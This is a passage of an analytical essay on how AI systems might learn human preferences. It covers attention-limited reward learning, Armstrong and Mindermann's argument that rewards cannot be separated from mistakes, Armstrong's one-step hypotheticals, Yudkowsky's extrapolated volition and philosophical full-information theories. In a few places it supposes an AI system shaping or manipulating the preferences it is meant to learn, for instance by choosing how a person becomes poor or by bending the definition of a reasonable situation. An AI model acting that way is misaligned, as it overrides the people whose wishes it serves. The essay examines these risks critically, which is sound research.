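Some recent work on reward learning still takes the options as given. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) specifies a set of options for each kind of feedback, such as two paths for a comparison and all possible paths for a demonstration. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same framework. Even in a comparison, a rater with two answers from a language model on her screen can miss the sentence that makes one of them wrong.

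Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this kind of inattention. The standard method for learning from comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and takes the difference between two scores to be the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that a rater prefers one to the other. Xing replaces this with

log-odds = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value the rater would find if she considered everything relevant, and β is the attention she gives to this pair. η is her tendency to favour one answer for some other reason, such as its format or position on the screen. If raters split evenly, the two answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few raters notice. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". The standard method treats both as a small difference in value.

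Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time, but they prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. If each pair comes up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by their total wins. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B would win 128 and A would win 120, so the model would rank B first.

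Collecting more votes doesn't fix this. Xing proves that for any scores and any levels of attention, some set of leans fits the votes exactly. Manzini and Mariotti found much the same difficulty when attention may vary with the menu.

Xing looked for signs of the problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. If each model had a single score, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) would add up to zero. In 15,001 votes on 32 models, 4.2 per cent of the variation didn't fit any set of scores, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The excess is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.008), but it is small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many people and many prompts, which can produce nonzero sums even if everyone pays full attention, so the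 data are consistent with Xing's theory but also with other explanations.

Measuring something besides the vote could help to tell close cases from hidden ones. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single answer carried almost no information about how far apart the bars were in quality, but response times were informative, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. People also tended to pick the bar they had looked at longer, though they may have done so because they were already leaning towards it. These results may not carry over to essays, where a slow rater may just be reading carefully.

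Researchers have started to collect or estimate this kind of evidence for language models. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) records how raters read a prompt and its two answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates how attentive each user is and filters out casual feedback before training. It treats each user's attentiveness as constant, but its discussion suggests letting attentiveness vary, because people may read long answers less carefully.

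A record can also leave out what the person did see. A doctor may have acted on a symptom that nobody entered in the database, which makes a good decision look like a bad one. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make an expert's actions appear optimal. A puzzling choice might therefore mean that the person saw less than the record contains, saw more than it contains, or wanted something unusual.

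### Separating wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner could not settle this by watching the person for longer and preferring the simplest explanation, even if it could already predict everything the person does.

They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function r, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy (what she does in each situation). The planner contains all her skill, biases and lapses of attention. An explanation fits if p(r) is the policy she actually follows.

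Imagine a canteen that hides the salads behind a pillar on weekdays and puts them by the till at weekends. A customer takes a burger every weekday and a salad every weekend. At least five explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Salad more than burgers | She picks the best thing she notices, and misses salads behind the pillar |
| Burgers more than salad | She picks the worst thing she notices, and misses salads behind the pillar |
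| Nothing in particular | She takes a burger on weekdays and a salad at weekends, whatever she wants |
| A burger on weekdays, a salad at weekends | She always picks what she wants most |
| Anything but a burger on weekdays, anything but a salad at weekends | She always picks what she wants least |

All five explanations will always predict the same lunches, although most people would find only one sensible, that she likes salad and missed it behind the pillar. Armstrong and Mindermann turn that explanation into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward function r and replacing the planner p with −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. The two reversals cancel, so (−p)(−r) = p(r). Every reward function fits her behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that outputs what she does regardless of the reward function.

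When explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair of planner and reward function. A program for the sensible pair needs only a short addition to produce the customer's behaviour, because the addition just applies the planner to the reward function. That program then needs only another short addition to produce any of the last three rows of the table, so those three explanations are close to the simplest possible. The opposite of the sensible explanation is also about as simple as the sensible one, because two minus signs turn one into the other.

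These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is and explain why, for example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time. If the sensible pair is that complex, a learner that favours simple explanations will choose one of the silly ones. Even if it isn't, the learner still can't choose between the sensible explanation and its opposite, and a system that picked the opposite would work against everything the customer wants.

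This is compatible with Manzini and Mariotti's result, because they recover a unique ranking from choices by assuming that people pick the best option they notice. Someone who prefers burgers and picks the worst option she notices, with the same attention as before, also takes the salad 30 per cent of the time and the burger 63 per cent of the time, and she would respond the same way to every change in the menu. Their result shows that the ranking is unique once we have settled what kind of planner she has.

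Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can derive from observation alone. People must already share some of these, they argue, since we often agree on what others want and when they have made a mistake. When we don't know which options a person considered, the theories of attention suggest that we need at least three:

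- She picks the best of the options she notices, by a ranking that does not change with the menu.
- What she notices depends on the menu only in some restricted way, as with an attention filter or fixed probabilities.
- When she ignores an option, that is a limit on her attention and not a sign of what she wants.

Observers can partly test the first two together, because some patterns of choice would contradict them. The third is harder to check. A voter who refuses to look at one party's candidates may be expressing a preference by ignoring them. Manzini and Mariotti point out that their model also describes someone who notices everything but is in the mood for each option only some of the time. Suppose she orders the burger and the waiter brings the salad by mistake. She will be pleased if she had overlooked the salad and annoyed if she wasn't in the mood for it. We can't tell which from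 her orders alone, but she could probably tell us if we asked. Armstrong's later proposal can use her answer because it looks for preferences in people's mental models instead of their behaviour.

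## Which situations count as reasonable?

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs at least one assumption that observation can't supply. Armstrong's 2019 proposal supplies one by defining a person's preferences as the judgements she makes inside her own mental models. When Mrs X pictures her evening and thinks it would be better with sushi, that thought is a preference. So is the thought that some action was a mistake, that someone is behaving foolishly, or that a stranger is dangerous. Armstrong acknowledges that nothing in the universe compels us to choose this definition.

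In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong explained that people's actions and words can both misrepresent what they want. Someone who knowingly lies says one thing but has another in mind, and he locates the preference in this mental model. This helps with the canteen customer who eats burgers on weekdays and salad at weekends. If she pictures a salad on Tuesday and thinks it would have been nicer than her burger, then she prefers salad. All five explanations predict the same lunches, so someone still has to find out what she pictured.

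Armstrong calls such judgements partial preferences. In the interview, he gives the example of a person who is going to the cinema and would like a friend to come along. Her model contains the film, herself, and whether the friend is there, and almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting it. The preference is partial because it is one of many she has, and because the model covers only a small part of the world.

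Armstrong discards any judgement a person makes outside a reasonable situation. He wrote *One-step hypothetical preferences* to specify which situations are reasonable, and it begins by defining a judgement.

### A judgement in symbols

W is the set of all possible worlds. A person thinks about the world using a model M, which contains variables that Armstrong calls properties, each with its own range of possible values. We describe a set of states in the model by listing the values that each property may take. A property the person has left open is unconstrained, meaning it may take any of its values. We can also join several such sets with "or".

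Armstrong illustrates this with gossip. Imagine that someone is thinking about four friends, whom we can call Amy, Ben, Cara and Dan. Her model has a yes/no property for each of the six pairs, recording whether those two are sleeping together. It also has a property for what each friend believes about each pair that doesn't include them, with the values "yes", "no" and "don't know". There are 12 of these, which makes 18 properties in all. She then hears that Ben is sleeping with Cara, but Amy doesn't realise it, and in fact Amy wrongly thinks that Cara is sleeping with Dan. In the formalism, this becomes a set of states s:

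- sleeping(Ben, Cara) = yes
- sleeping(Cara, Dan) = no
- Amy's belief about Ben and Cara = no, or don't know
- Amy's belief about Cara and Dan = yes

The other 14 properties are unconstrained, so s contains about 1.9 million of the model's 34 million possible states. Nobody who hears the gossip considers each of these states, and Armstrong notes that the encoding is unintuitive compared with how our brains take in such a sentence. The encoding describes what the person is thinking about, but her brain may store the thought quite differently.

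So far, "Ben" is just a label inside the model. A grounding function g connects the model to reality by mapping each set of states to a set of worlds, so that g(s) contains the worlds in which the real Ben is sleeping with the real Cara, and so on. In the interview, Armstrong suggested testing a proposed grounding by its predictions. If a pattern of neural firing stands for rabbits, it should help us predict that there is a rabbit nearby or that the person is about to talk about one. If a pattern we thought stood for hunger occurred only when the person was having sex, we would have to drop that grounding.

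The last ingredient is the judgement itself, a function J that takes two sets of states and gives a number. The number is positive if the person thinks the first set is better and negative if she thinks it is worse. Its size is the weight of the preference, meaning how strongly she holds it, which Armstrong admits is difficult to define. J is a partial function, so it has no value for pairs that she hasn't compared, but she must have compared at least one pair. It is also antisymmetric, which means that swapping the two sets reverses the sign:

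J(s′, s) = −J(s, s′).

Let s′ be the same gossip, except that Amy correctly believes Cara and Dan are not sleeping together. Someone who values honesty might judge that J(s, s′) = −1, because she thinks it is worse for Amy to believe something false. Then J(s′, s) = 1.

Like "sushi tonight", each version of the gossip covers worlds that differ in far more than Amy's beliefs, but the person who judged it presumably meant to compare cases that were otherwise alike. Armstrong built this into a later definition, in *Partial preferences and models*, which splits a world into a part y that the person is thinking about and a background z, and has her compare two values of y against the same background. But he soon found, in *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, that two values are too few for a thought as simple as "the more people smile, the better the world is". The earlier function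 J can express that thought by setting J(n smiles, m smiles) = n − m for every n and m, but it doesn't keep the background fixed.

### What may prompt a judgement

People seldom use more than one of these models at a time, and often they use none. Armstrong borrows a comparison from Wei Dai, who pointed out that translators have a great deal of knowledge about words that they can't reach by introspection, only when someone gives them a sentence. Similarly, a person may need a prompt to make a judgement she was already disposed to make.

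Armstrong calls such a prompt a hypothetical, which he defines as a possible short intervention that causes someone to use a mental model and judge something within it. A friend's question, an email, or something striking on a television in the background could do this. The person doesn't have to reply, because the judgement is the thought itself.

Let H be the set of interventions that could happen to her between time t and a slightly later time t′. A map f takes each intervention h in H to the model and judgement that it would bring about:

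f(h) = (M, J).

Armstrong suggests that the window from t to t′ might last a week. Many moments are bad for reflection, and a week gives the person some better ones. He thinks instinctive reactions are very informative too, though. In effect, a situation is reasonable if the person is living her normal life with at most one short intervention.

He puts three limits on the intervention to capture something close to her initial reaction, before anybody has had much chance to change her. It must be short, come first in the window, and not put her in an unusual mental state. Each limit excludes something the other two would allow. A six-hour interview about politics could come first in the window and leave her in a normal mental state. A follow-up question can be short and ordinary, but the question before it may already have affected her answer. An injection that makes her crave sushi takes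 only seconds and could come first.

In the 1950 survey on foreign journalists, the rule about coming first would keep only each person's answer to the question they heard first. Of those answers, 36 per cent were in favour of the communist journalists and 90 per cent were in favour of the Americans. This removes the effect of question order, but it would presumably leave many respondents with a double standard that they gave up as soon as they had considered both cases.

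A commenter on Armstrong's violin example made a related objection. Armstrong had written that after one or two questions, the person's attitude would change and any further data would be tainted. The commenter asked why the original data wasn't the tainted part, since we normally expect people's opinions to become more valid when they think for longer. The objection seems right about the journalists, where the second question supplied a relevant comparison. Armstrong's rule can partly accommodate it, because "Should each country admit the other's journalists?" is also short and can also come first, so its answer would count alongside the other two. But a comparison that takes an hour to explain would not fit into any short question, even if it were fair.

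The question can be about something entirely new to the person. Armstrong wants to include philosophical thought experiments she hasn't encountered, such as the trolley problem (whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five), and ideas that cut across her usual political loyalties. He calls these one-step hypotheticals. A "zero-step" hypothetical is a more usual question, such as one about her taste in music. One-step hypotheticals go slightly beyond her present opinions, but not nearly as far as theories that ask what she would want if she were smarter or knew more.

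Even a short question can require a lot of reasoning. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of a relic threatened by the fire at Notre-Dame. Ten firefighters could go in to save it, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Armstrong imagines himself reasoning that the relic is certainly not part of the True Cross but has a lot of history, and that millions of people might appreciate it in future. He treats the risk as roughly equivalent to one certain death. The firefighters accepted such risks when they took the job, but they are probably young and have a lot of life to lose. He concludes that they should stay out, but would change his mind if the danger were smaller or the relic more valuable.

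Armstrong does not count this conclusion as a partial preference, because no single model contains it. He counts the separate judgements about history, young lives and other people's satisfaction, and treats the way the reasoning connects them as a partial meta-preference. Someone who just thinks "no object is worth a life" has made one comparison in one model, so her answer does count. This sensibly avoids treating a long argument like a gut reaction. But it also means that the AI system has to recombine the separate judgements, and the result could differ from the conclusion the reasoner reached.

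### Estimating the map

Nobody could observe all of f directly. For each intervention, f gives the judgement the person would make if that intervention came first, and only one intervention can come first each week. So even an AI system that questioned her every Monday would observe only one value of f for each window and have to estimate the rest. Armstrong calls the map highly idealised and counterfactual. He would have the AI estimate f and use the estimate to work out what she prefers.

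Armstrong uses the man pricing a violin to suggest how this might work. If the AI had a good enough model of the man's brain, it could simulate his answer to every version of the question. Without one, it can ask him once or perhaps twice, and if it knows nothing else about him, its estimate will be crude. But it could watch him over a longer period and learn how he values things in general. If the same biases affect all his valuations, the AI can learn much more from a single price.

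Suppose the man offers 25 per cent less than his average in the morning and 20 per cent more when someone describes an object as handmade, a pattern that holds across many other objects. One morning he says he would pay £4.50 for the handmade violin. Dividing by 0.75 to correct for the time of day gives £6, and dividing that by 1.2 to remove the effect of the word "handmade" gives £5. The AI should make the second correction only if his liking for handmade things is a passing reaction to the word rather than a taste he endorses. The AI could not learn which it is from prices alone, however many it collected, so Armstrong turns to the man's meta-preferences.

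The method also assumes that his biases carry over from one object to the next, which is plausible for household goods. But for moral questions he has never considered, the AI would have few similar judgements to learn from, so its estimate of f would be weakest for the one-step hypotheticals that Armstrong particularly wants to include.

### Does a question reveal a preference or create one?

The commenter Avturchin asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice, which they then stick to in order to stay consistent. He said he might give a random answer about the rights of a Neanderthal tribe and later find reasons why it had to be true.

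Armstrong replied that he expected a bit of both. Different wordings may bring different models to mind or produce different judgements within the same model. The same words can also have a different effect at another time or from another speaker. He therefore expects one-step hypotheticals to contradict each other more than ordinary questions do. But he doesn't expect the answers to be completely random, and he thinks we can learn from which questions lead to which answers.

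For example, suppose that Mrs X would support rights for the tribe whenever the question calls them "people", and oppose those rights whenever it calls them "a species". Neither answer is her settled view on Neanderthals, but we can still infer from the pattern that she thinks people should have rights and is unsure who counts as a person. If her answers followed no pattern, we would learn only that she had no view. So Armstrong is right that we can learn from contradictory answers, but what we learn may be about her other preferences and may leave the original question open. In that case, a system that needs an answer about the tribe will get it from the rule for combining her judgements.

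Armstrong dismissed the worry about later rationalisation because nobody would actually carry out all these interventions. This is a good reply for the definition, since f describes what a person would think if asked, and if nobody asks her, she has no answer to defend afterwards. It is weaker in practice, because an AI system that can't simulate her has to ask her something. Armstrong seems to accept this, since he remarks that only one or two questions are possible before a person's attitude changes.

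Another complication is that f gives exactly one judgement for each intervention. If King is right that much of the instability in survey answers comes from randomness intrinsic to people, the same question at the same moment could have produced either of two answers. We would then have to replace f(h) with a set of probabilities. An AI system could work with those, but 50–50 odds might mean that the person is torn between two strong preferences or that she has no preference at all. The weight of each judgement might distinguish the two cases, if we could measure it.

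### Apples today, oranges tomorrow

Gordon Worley, another commenter, doubted that J is antisymmetric. Today he judges the state "I eat an apple" to be better than the state "I eat an orange", and tomorrow he judges the opposite, which looks like a violation.

Strictly speaking, a preference that reverses from one day to the next doesn't violate antisymmetry, because antisymmetry constrains a single judgement function and each intervention produces its own. Suppose J₁ is Worley's judgement function today and J₂ is tomorrow's, with a for an apple and o for an orange. We might have J₁(a, o) = 1 and J₁(o, a) = −1, and J₂(a, o) = −1 and J₂(o, a) = 1. Both functions are antisymmetric, but they disagree with each other, as Armstrong already expects of judgements from different times. We could also add the day to the model as another property. Worley would then be comparing an apple today with an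 orange today, which removes the disagreement.

Worley had also thought of the second answer, and it worried him because he had left out a relevant property of an extremely simple preference without noticing. If that happens so easily with fruit, an AI system built on this formalism could miss things that matter much more. For example, it might record that he prefers apples and fill his house with them.

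In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong argues that tastes can depend on circumstances. Someone might prefer apples during the week and oranges at weekends, or want oranges only if she has been eating apples for days. He also raises a harder case, in which a person wants apples now and wrongly believes she will still want them tomorrow, when she will want oranges. If we ask her today what she wants for tomorrow, she will sincerely say apples. Armstrong calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals, and a strong practical argument for assessing people's preferences over time rather than at a single moment.

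He thinks that meta-preferences could solve the problem in theory. Even today, she may want to be able to follow her different tastes at different times. A system that respected this wish would let her choose her fruit tomorrow, whatever she predicted. That would protect her from her own bad forecast, as long as she has the wish and is asked a question that reveals it. One commenter suspected that people very commonly want to be free to follow whims they can't explain, and said he hadn't seen anyone model this well.

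In their exchange, Worley accepted that making preferences depend on circumstances was an improvement. But he remained cautious about whether the theory was complete, because the idea had been unobvious enough that Armstrong needed to write a post about it. Armstrong called this a valid point. Worley also doubted that anything in the human mind actually is a preference. He thinks we see a pattern in what people do and treat it as a thing. Armstrong is proposing a definition, so he needs the brain to contain identifiable models and comparisons, but not an object that matches the everyday word. Whether those models and comparisons exist in a usable form is a question for neuroscience. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong described this part of the project as much more empirical, and suggested that people might note down their thoughts while researchers look for matching changes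 in the brain.

### Preferences with conditions attached

Conditions cause more trouble when they concern what a person should come to value. *Conditional meta-preferences* lists some common ones. People would want to accept a philosophical position if given a very convincing argument for it, or to give up a cause if acting on it led to disasters. A person might also want to keep a belief despite strong contrary evidence, unless most of her friends turned against it.

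Suppose Mrs X, sitting in her kitchen, thinks she wants to believe any moral theory that convinces her, however long it takes to explain. She is in a reasonable situation, so her wish counts. But to act on it, an AI system would have to work out which theories could convince her, including those that would take months of skilled argument. Armstrong excluded the judgements she would make after such argument, but acting on her wish would make them all count, and the system could then choose among the theories.

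Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a short stream of data, unlikely to manipulate the person, could meet its condition. He would also give it more weight if it fits a consistent story about who she is or wants to be. "I don't want this jam if it has peanuts in it" passes easily, since she only has to read the label, but the wish to believe any long and convincing theory fails.

This rule is imperfect because length is only a rough guide to manipulation. Someone who wants to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters may have to wait twenty years to see the results. Her wish is sensible even though it depends on a very long stream of data, and a strict limit would exclude it along with the dangerous one.

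The rule also depends on what has already happened to her. Two sisters might have the same character, but one spent last year reading a long political theory and now believes it, while the other would believe it if she read the same books next year. The first sister's belief is already part of what she thinks, so it shapes the judgements that count, while the second sister's disposition to be convinced is ignored. Armstrong can defend this because he defines preferences at or around one moment, and the sisters do differ at that moment. But his limits apply only to what happens within the window, so they do nothing about manipulation that took place before it.

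A person's judgements about other lives she might lead raise a similar question. *Models of preferences in distant situations* considers someone who is not poor, and compares three claims about her:

- If she were poor, she would put consumption before saving.
- She now thinks that if she were poor, she would put saving first.
- She now thinks that if she were poor, her personal accountant would advise her on how much to save.

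Armstrong discards the last of these because it contains a factual mistake. The first describes a preference she doesn't have and may never have. It may also depend on how she became poor, since medical bills, alcoholism and one bad investment could each leave her with different priorities. An AI system that expected to act on her later preferences could influence them by choosing how she became poor. The second claim describes what she thinks now, but it is wrong about how she would feel. If she did become poor, she might resent the choices her richer self had made for her.

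The limits on interventions favour the second claim. Walking past a restaurant is a small enough change that Armstrong can credit Mr Y with the desire he would have had there, but becoming poor is too large a change. Armstrong doesn't insist on this, though. He says the final result should be acceptable whichever judgement the system prioritises, and he treats this as a test that any good method of combining preferences ought to pass.

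### What Armstrong leaves open

Armstrong gives no figure for how short an intervention has to be, but his earlier post *New circumstances, new values?* (2017) suggests that minutes are the wrong unit. In it, he observed that most people accept a pleasant ten-minute conversation between two people who disagree but object to brainwashing, and asked what happens when such a conversation is brainwashing. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which involved persuasion far milder than brainwashing, the AI systems beat coached debaters only when they could write faster and at greater length than people do. So a limit in minutes would allow a fast writer much more influence than a slow one.

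We could instead measure how much an intervention changes the person by comparing the answers she would give to a long list of unrelated questions with and without it. If a conversation about sushi alters her views on immigration, it has changed her too much. This test is closer to Armstrong's purpose, but it requires a good estimate of f before we can say which interventions belong in H. It also can't distinguish a question that manipulates her from one that reminds her of something important, because both may change many of her answers.

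The meaning of "first" is also unclear. Armstrong's examples of interventions include emails and background television, and most people encounter dozens of those a day. If ordinary events counted, almost no intervention later in the week would be valid. He presumably means the first thing that someone adds to the life the person would have led anyway. But on that reading, an advertisement she was always going to see is part of her normal life, however manipulative it is.

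A longer window covers more of a person's moods but gives their preferences more time to change. A five-minute window would include Mrs X only when she was hungry, and a morning window would miss the evening judgements that the man pricing the violin might trust more. A week, which Armstrong offers only as an example, includes both the weekday preference for apples and the weekend preference for oranges. A year would cover more moods, but people fall ill, change jobs and lose relatives in a year, so their judgements in January and December might not belong to one set of preferences.

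Armstrong says he would not want the AI system itself to manipulate the definition of a reasonable situation, but he doesn't say who should set it. The designers could choose one set of limits for everyone, but this would treat a person who changes her mind after every conversation the same as one who never does. Each person could instead choose her own limits, but then somebody would have to decide what situation she should be in when she chooses them.

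## Can "reasonable" be defined without already knowing what people value?

Mrs X can't set her own limits, because we would need to know which situations are reasonable before we could trust her choice. Armstrong's whole definition can be accused of circularity for a similar reason. He uses reasonable situations to define what a person values, but calling a situation reasonable means judging that the influences on that person are legitimate, which looks like a value judgement.

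The definition would be circular if reasonable situations were just the ones that the person trusts. Let R be the set of reasonable situations and P(R) the preferences she forms in them. We would need P(R) to find R, but P(R) depends on R. We could look for a set R that she endorses whenever she is in one of its situations, but there may be several. At home, Mrs X might trust what she thinks on quiet evenings and distrust anything she thought on a retreat with a strict religious order. On the retreat, she might trust only what she thinks there. Both sets pass the test, so passing it doesn't determine which preferences are hers.

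Armstrong requires an intervention to be short, to come first in the week and not to put the person in an unusual mental state. We could check the first two requirements without knowing what the person values, so his definition is not strictly circular. But we also need a reason to choose these limits over others, and the obvious reason is that they exclude influences we think illegitimate.

### A drug, a lecture and a month of study

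Suppose Mrs X eats meat and has never worried about it, until something leads her to think she should stop. It might be an injection that makes the smell of meat disgust her, an hour's lecture by a brilliant speaker, or a month of reading about farms, animal minds and ethics. Most people would probably dismiss her new view after the injection, hesitate over the lecture and respect the month of study. We can try to reproduce those reactions with tests that mention only facts:

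| Test | Injection | Lecture | Month of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes only a few minutes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| It leaves her unrelated opinions alone | Passes | Probably passes | May fail |
| It involves no false statements | Passes | May pass | May pass |
| It couldn't have led her just as easily to the opposite view | Fails | May fail | Probably passes |
| She approves of it afterwards | May pass | Probably passes | Probably passes |

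The injection does better than the month of study on the tests for length and side effects, even though the study is more reasonable. It also passes the test for false statements, because it involves no statements. Her approval afterwards is weak evidence if the same influence produced it.

The test about the opposite view does best. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a similar test, in which a method of persuasion counts as more suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. That would exclude the injection, and also a speaker who can convince an audience of anything. But people who grow attached to their home town and family would have grown just as attached to different ones, and few of us think those attachments illegitimate. The test also misses some suspicious influences, because their effect depends on their content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods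 or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel could think that it brainwashes people or that it shows them a more compelling view of life, but after reading it she would think the second.

Even the rule against drugs needs interpretation. Someone who has wanted nothing for months may start taking an antidepressant and want to see her friends again, and she might well say that the drug gave her back her own preferences. We can't apply Armstrong's limit on unusual mental states to her case until we define "unusual". If it means unusual for her, and she has been depressed for years, her recovery is the unusual state. If it means rare among people, we would have to discard the judgements of anyone with a rare temperament. If it means unhealthy, the definition depends on a value judgement.

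Armstrong's limits exclude both the month of study and the injection. This makes more sense if we read the limits as a precaution rather than a judgment of each influence. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is similar. It stops some people who could have driven safely, and the police can enforce it with a breathalyser without judging what makes driving dangerous. But the legislators who set it had to weigh deaths against convenience. Similarly, an AI system could apply limits on length and order without knowing what anyone values, but the people who chose those limits would have needed to rely on their own values to choose them well.

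### What people would want under ideal conditions

The opposite policy is to count what people would want after as much study as possible. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a goal of this kind for a very powerful AI. He introduces it with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition.

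For harder questions, the AI would have to predict what people would want under several conditions:

- If they knew more. Fred would ask for box B.
- If they thought faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- If they were more the people they wished they were. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts others. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of his volition.
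- If they had grown up farther together. The AI would predict how people develop in one another's company, not alone in a padded cell.

The AI would act on these predictions only where they agree strongly enough across humanity. Yudkowsky gives them less influence if they are uncertain, contradict themselves, or would be hard to explain to the people concerned. He also wants the AI to be quicker to heed a warning than to follow an instruction. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

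Armstrong discards all these conditions because they are so far from typical. He doesn't treat what Mrs X would think if she were much wiser as evidence of what she prefers now, but he does count her present wishes about such extrapolation. If she thinks in her kitchen that she would like her preferences to be closer to the ones Yudkowsky's procedure would produce, she has formed a meta-preference in a reasonable situation. Extrapolation therefore matters in her case only because she wants it to, and it need not matter for someone who finds the idea repellent.

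It is less clear how an AI system could act on her wish. Armstrong's rule for conditional preferences allows only a short stream of data, but she would need a very long one to become much wiser. Applied strictly, the rule would block a wish he says he keeps. A system could still partly respect the wish by giving more weight to whichever of her present judgements rest on better information.

Armstrong and Yudkowsky would both give Fred box B. In Fred's mental model, the diamond is what has value, and he wants box A only because he thinks the diamond is there. In Armstrong's own example, someone wants to date a particular person because he expects it to make him happy and respected. The system would record that he wants to be happy and respected, and would steer him away from that person if he is wrong about what dating them would bring. So the two proposals give different answers only where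 learning or reflection would change what somebody wants for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's procedure doesn't avoid the circularity either. He says the AI might decline to model some social influences and shouldn't search for the most appealing trash television. He adds that it should extrapolate people's wishes as they would wish it to, so it would check whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition implies. This gives Fred some say over the method, but programmers would first have to write a procedure that can work out his answer. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and call that extrapolating his volition. The essay *coherent extrapolated dreaming* similarly objects that the proposal has no theory of what kind of thing can become wise.

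### An adviser who understands every life

Philosophers had already met this difficulty when they tried to define what is good for a person. Richard Brandt proposed that "good" should mean what someone would desire after "value-free reflection", which he also called cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes the process. The person takes the scientific knowledge of her day, facts that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of this information that would have a specific effect on her desires. Nobody tells her what to want, and the desires that survive count as rational.

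Peter Railton's definition, which Loeb (1995) quotes, adds a step. A person's good is what she would want *herself* to want or pursue if she looked at her present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The extra step matters because a fully informed person would not need a map, but she would want her lost self to have one. Norlin (1995) calls this better-informed self an "Ideal Advisor".

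Brandt's reflection would be what Armstrong needs if it were value-free, but information can be vivid in more than one way. A film of a slaughterhouse and a memory of her grandmother's Sunday roast would both inform Mrs X about meat, and they would probably shift her preferences in opposite directions. Someone has to decide which to present, in what order and how often, and the facts about meat don't determine those choices.

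In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, the philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) raises the deeper problem of how to choose between lives that would turn us into different people, such as a religious life and a secular one, or a life in the arts and one in business. Suppose Mrs X is deciding whether to enter a convent or start a company. Anyone advising her must understand both lives from the inside, because a list of facts about prayer doesn't convey what prayer means to a believer. After twenty years in the convent, Mrs X would love silence and find commerce empty, but after twenty years in business she would love taking risks and find silence dull.

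The adviser could compare these lives in several ways, but each raises a problem. If she takes on each outlook in turn, she will prefer the convent as a nun and the company as a businesswoman, and neither standpoint is fair to both lives. If she holds both lives in mind at once, each may change how the other seems to her. The nun's peace might depend on her never having experienced success in business, in which case someone who has experienced it can't know that peace as the nun does. Judging by Mrs X's present values would give the adviser a stable standpoint, but it belongs to a woman who has tried neither life, and the information was supposed to improve on it. We could also add a standard, such as favouring the calmer outlook, but then that standard would decide the question, and we would have to defend it as a value.

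Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the whole approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes his observation that the limitations these theories remove are fundamental to how we come to value things.

Armstrong's definition avoids this objection because it relies on the judgement of the actual Mrs X in an ordinary week, with her limitations intact. But it therefore can't take account of what she would have learned in the convent. Her present ideals can still guide the choice. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's complaint that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives and so leave no proper place for the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that her ideals can count among those motives. Armstrong similarly treats a wish to be more generous, for example,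 as one of a person's meta-preferences.

Armstrong's definition also follows the pattern of one that the philosopher David Lewis gave in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), where something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis recognises that this is only a schema until we specify, among other things, what valuing is, what sorts of thing we can value, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. In Armstrong's definition, valuing is judging one thing better than another in a mental model, the things valued are sets of states in that model, and "we" are one person at or around one moment. Armstrong also replaces "ideal" with "reasonable", a standard that is easier for a person to meet but that somebody still has to choose.

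### Can the facts choose for us?

Carlsmith has been drawn to the view that what we should value depends on what an idealised version of us would value, but he argues that no fact about the world, or about us, settles which idealisation to use.

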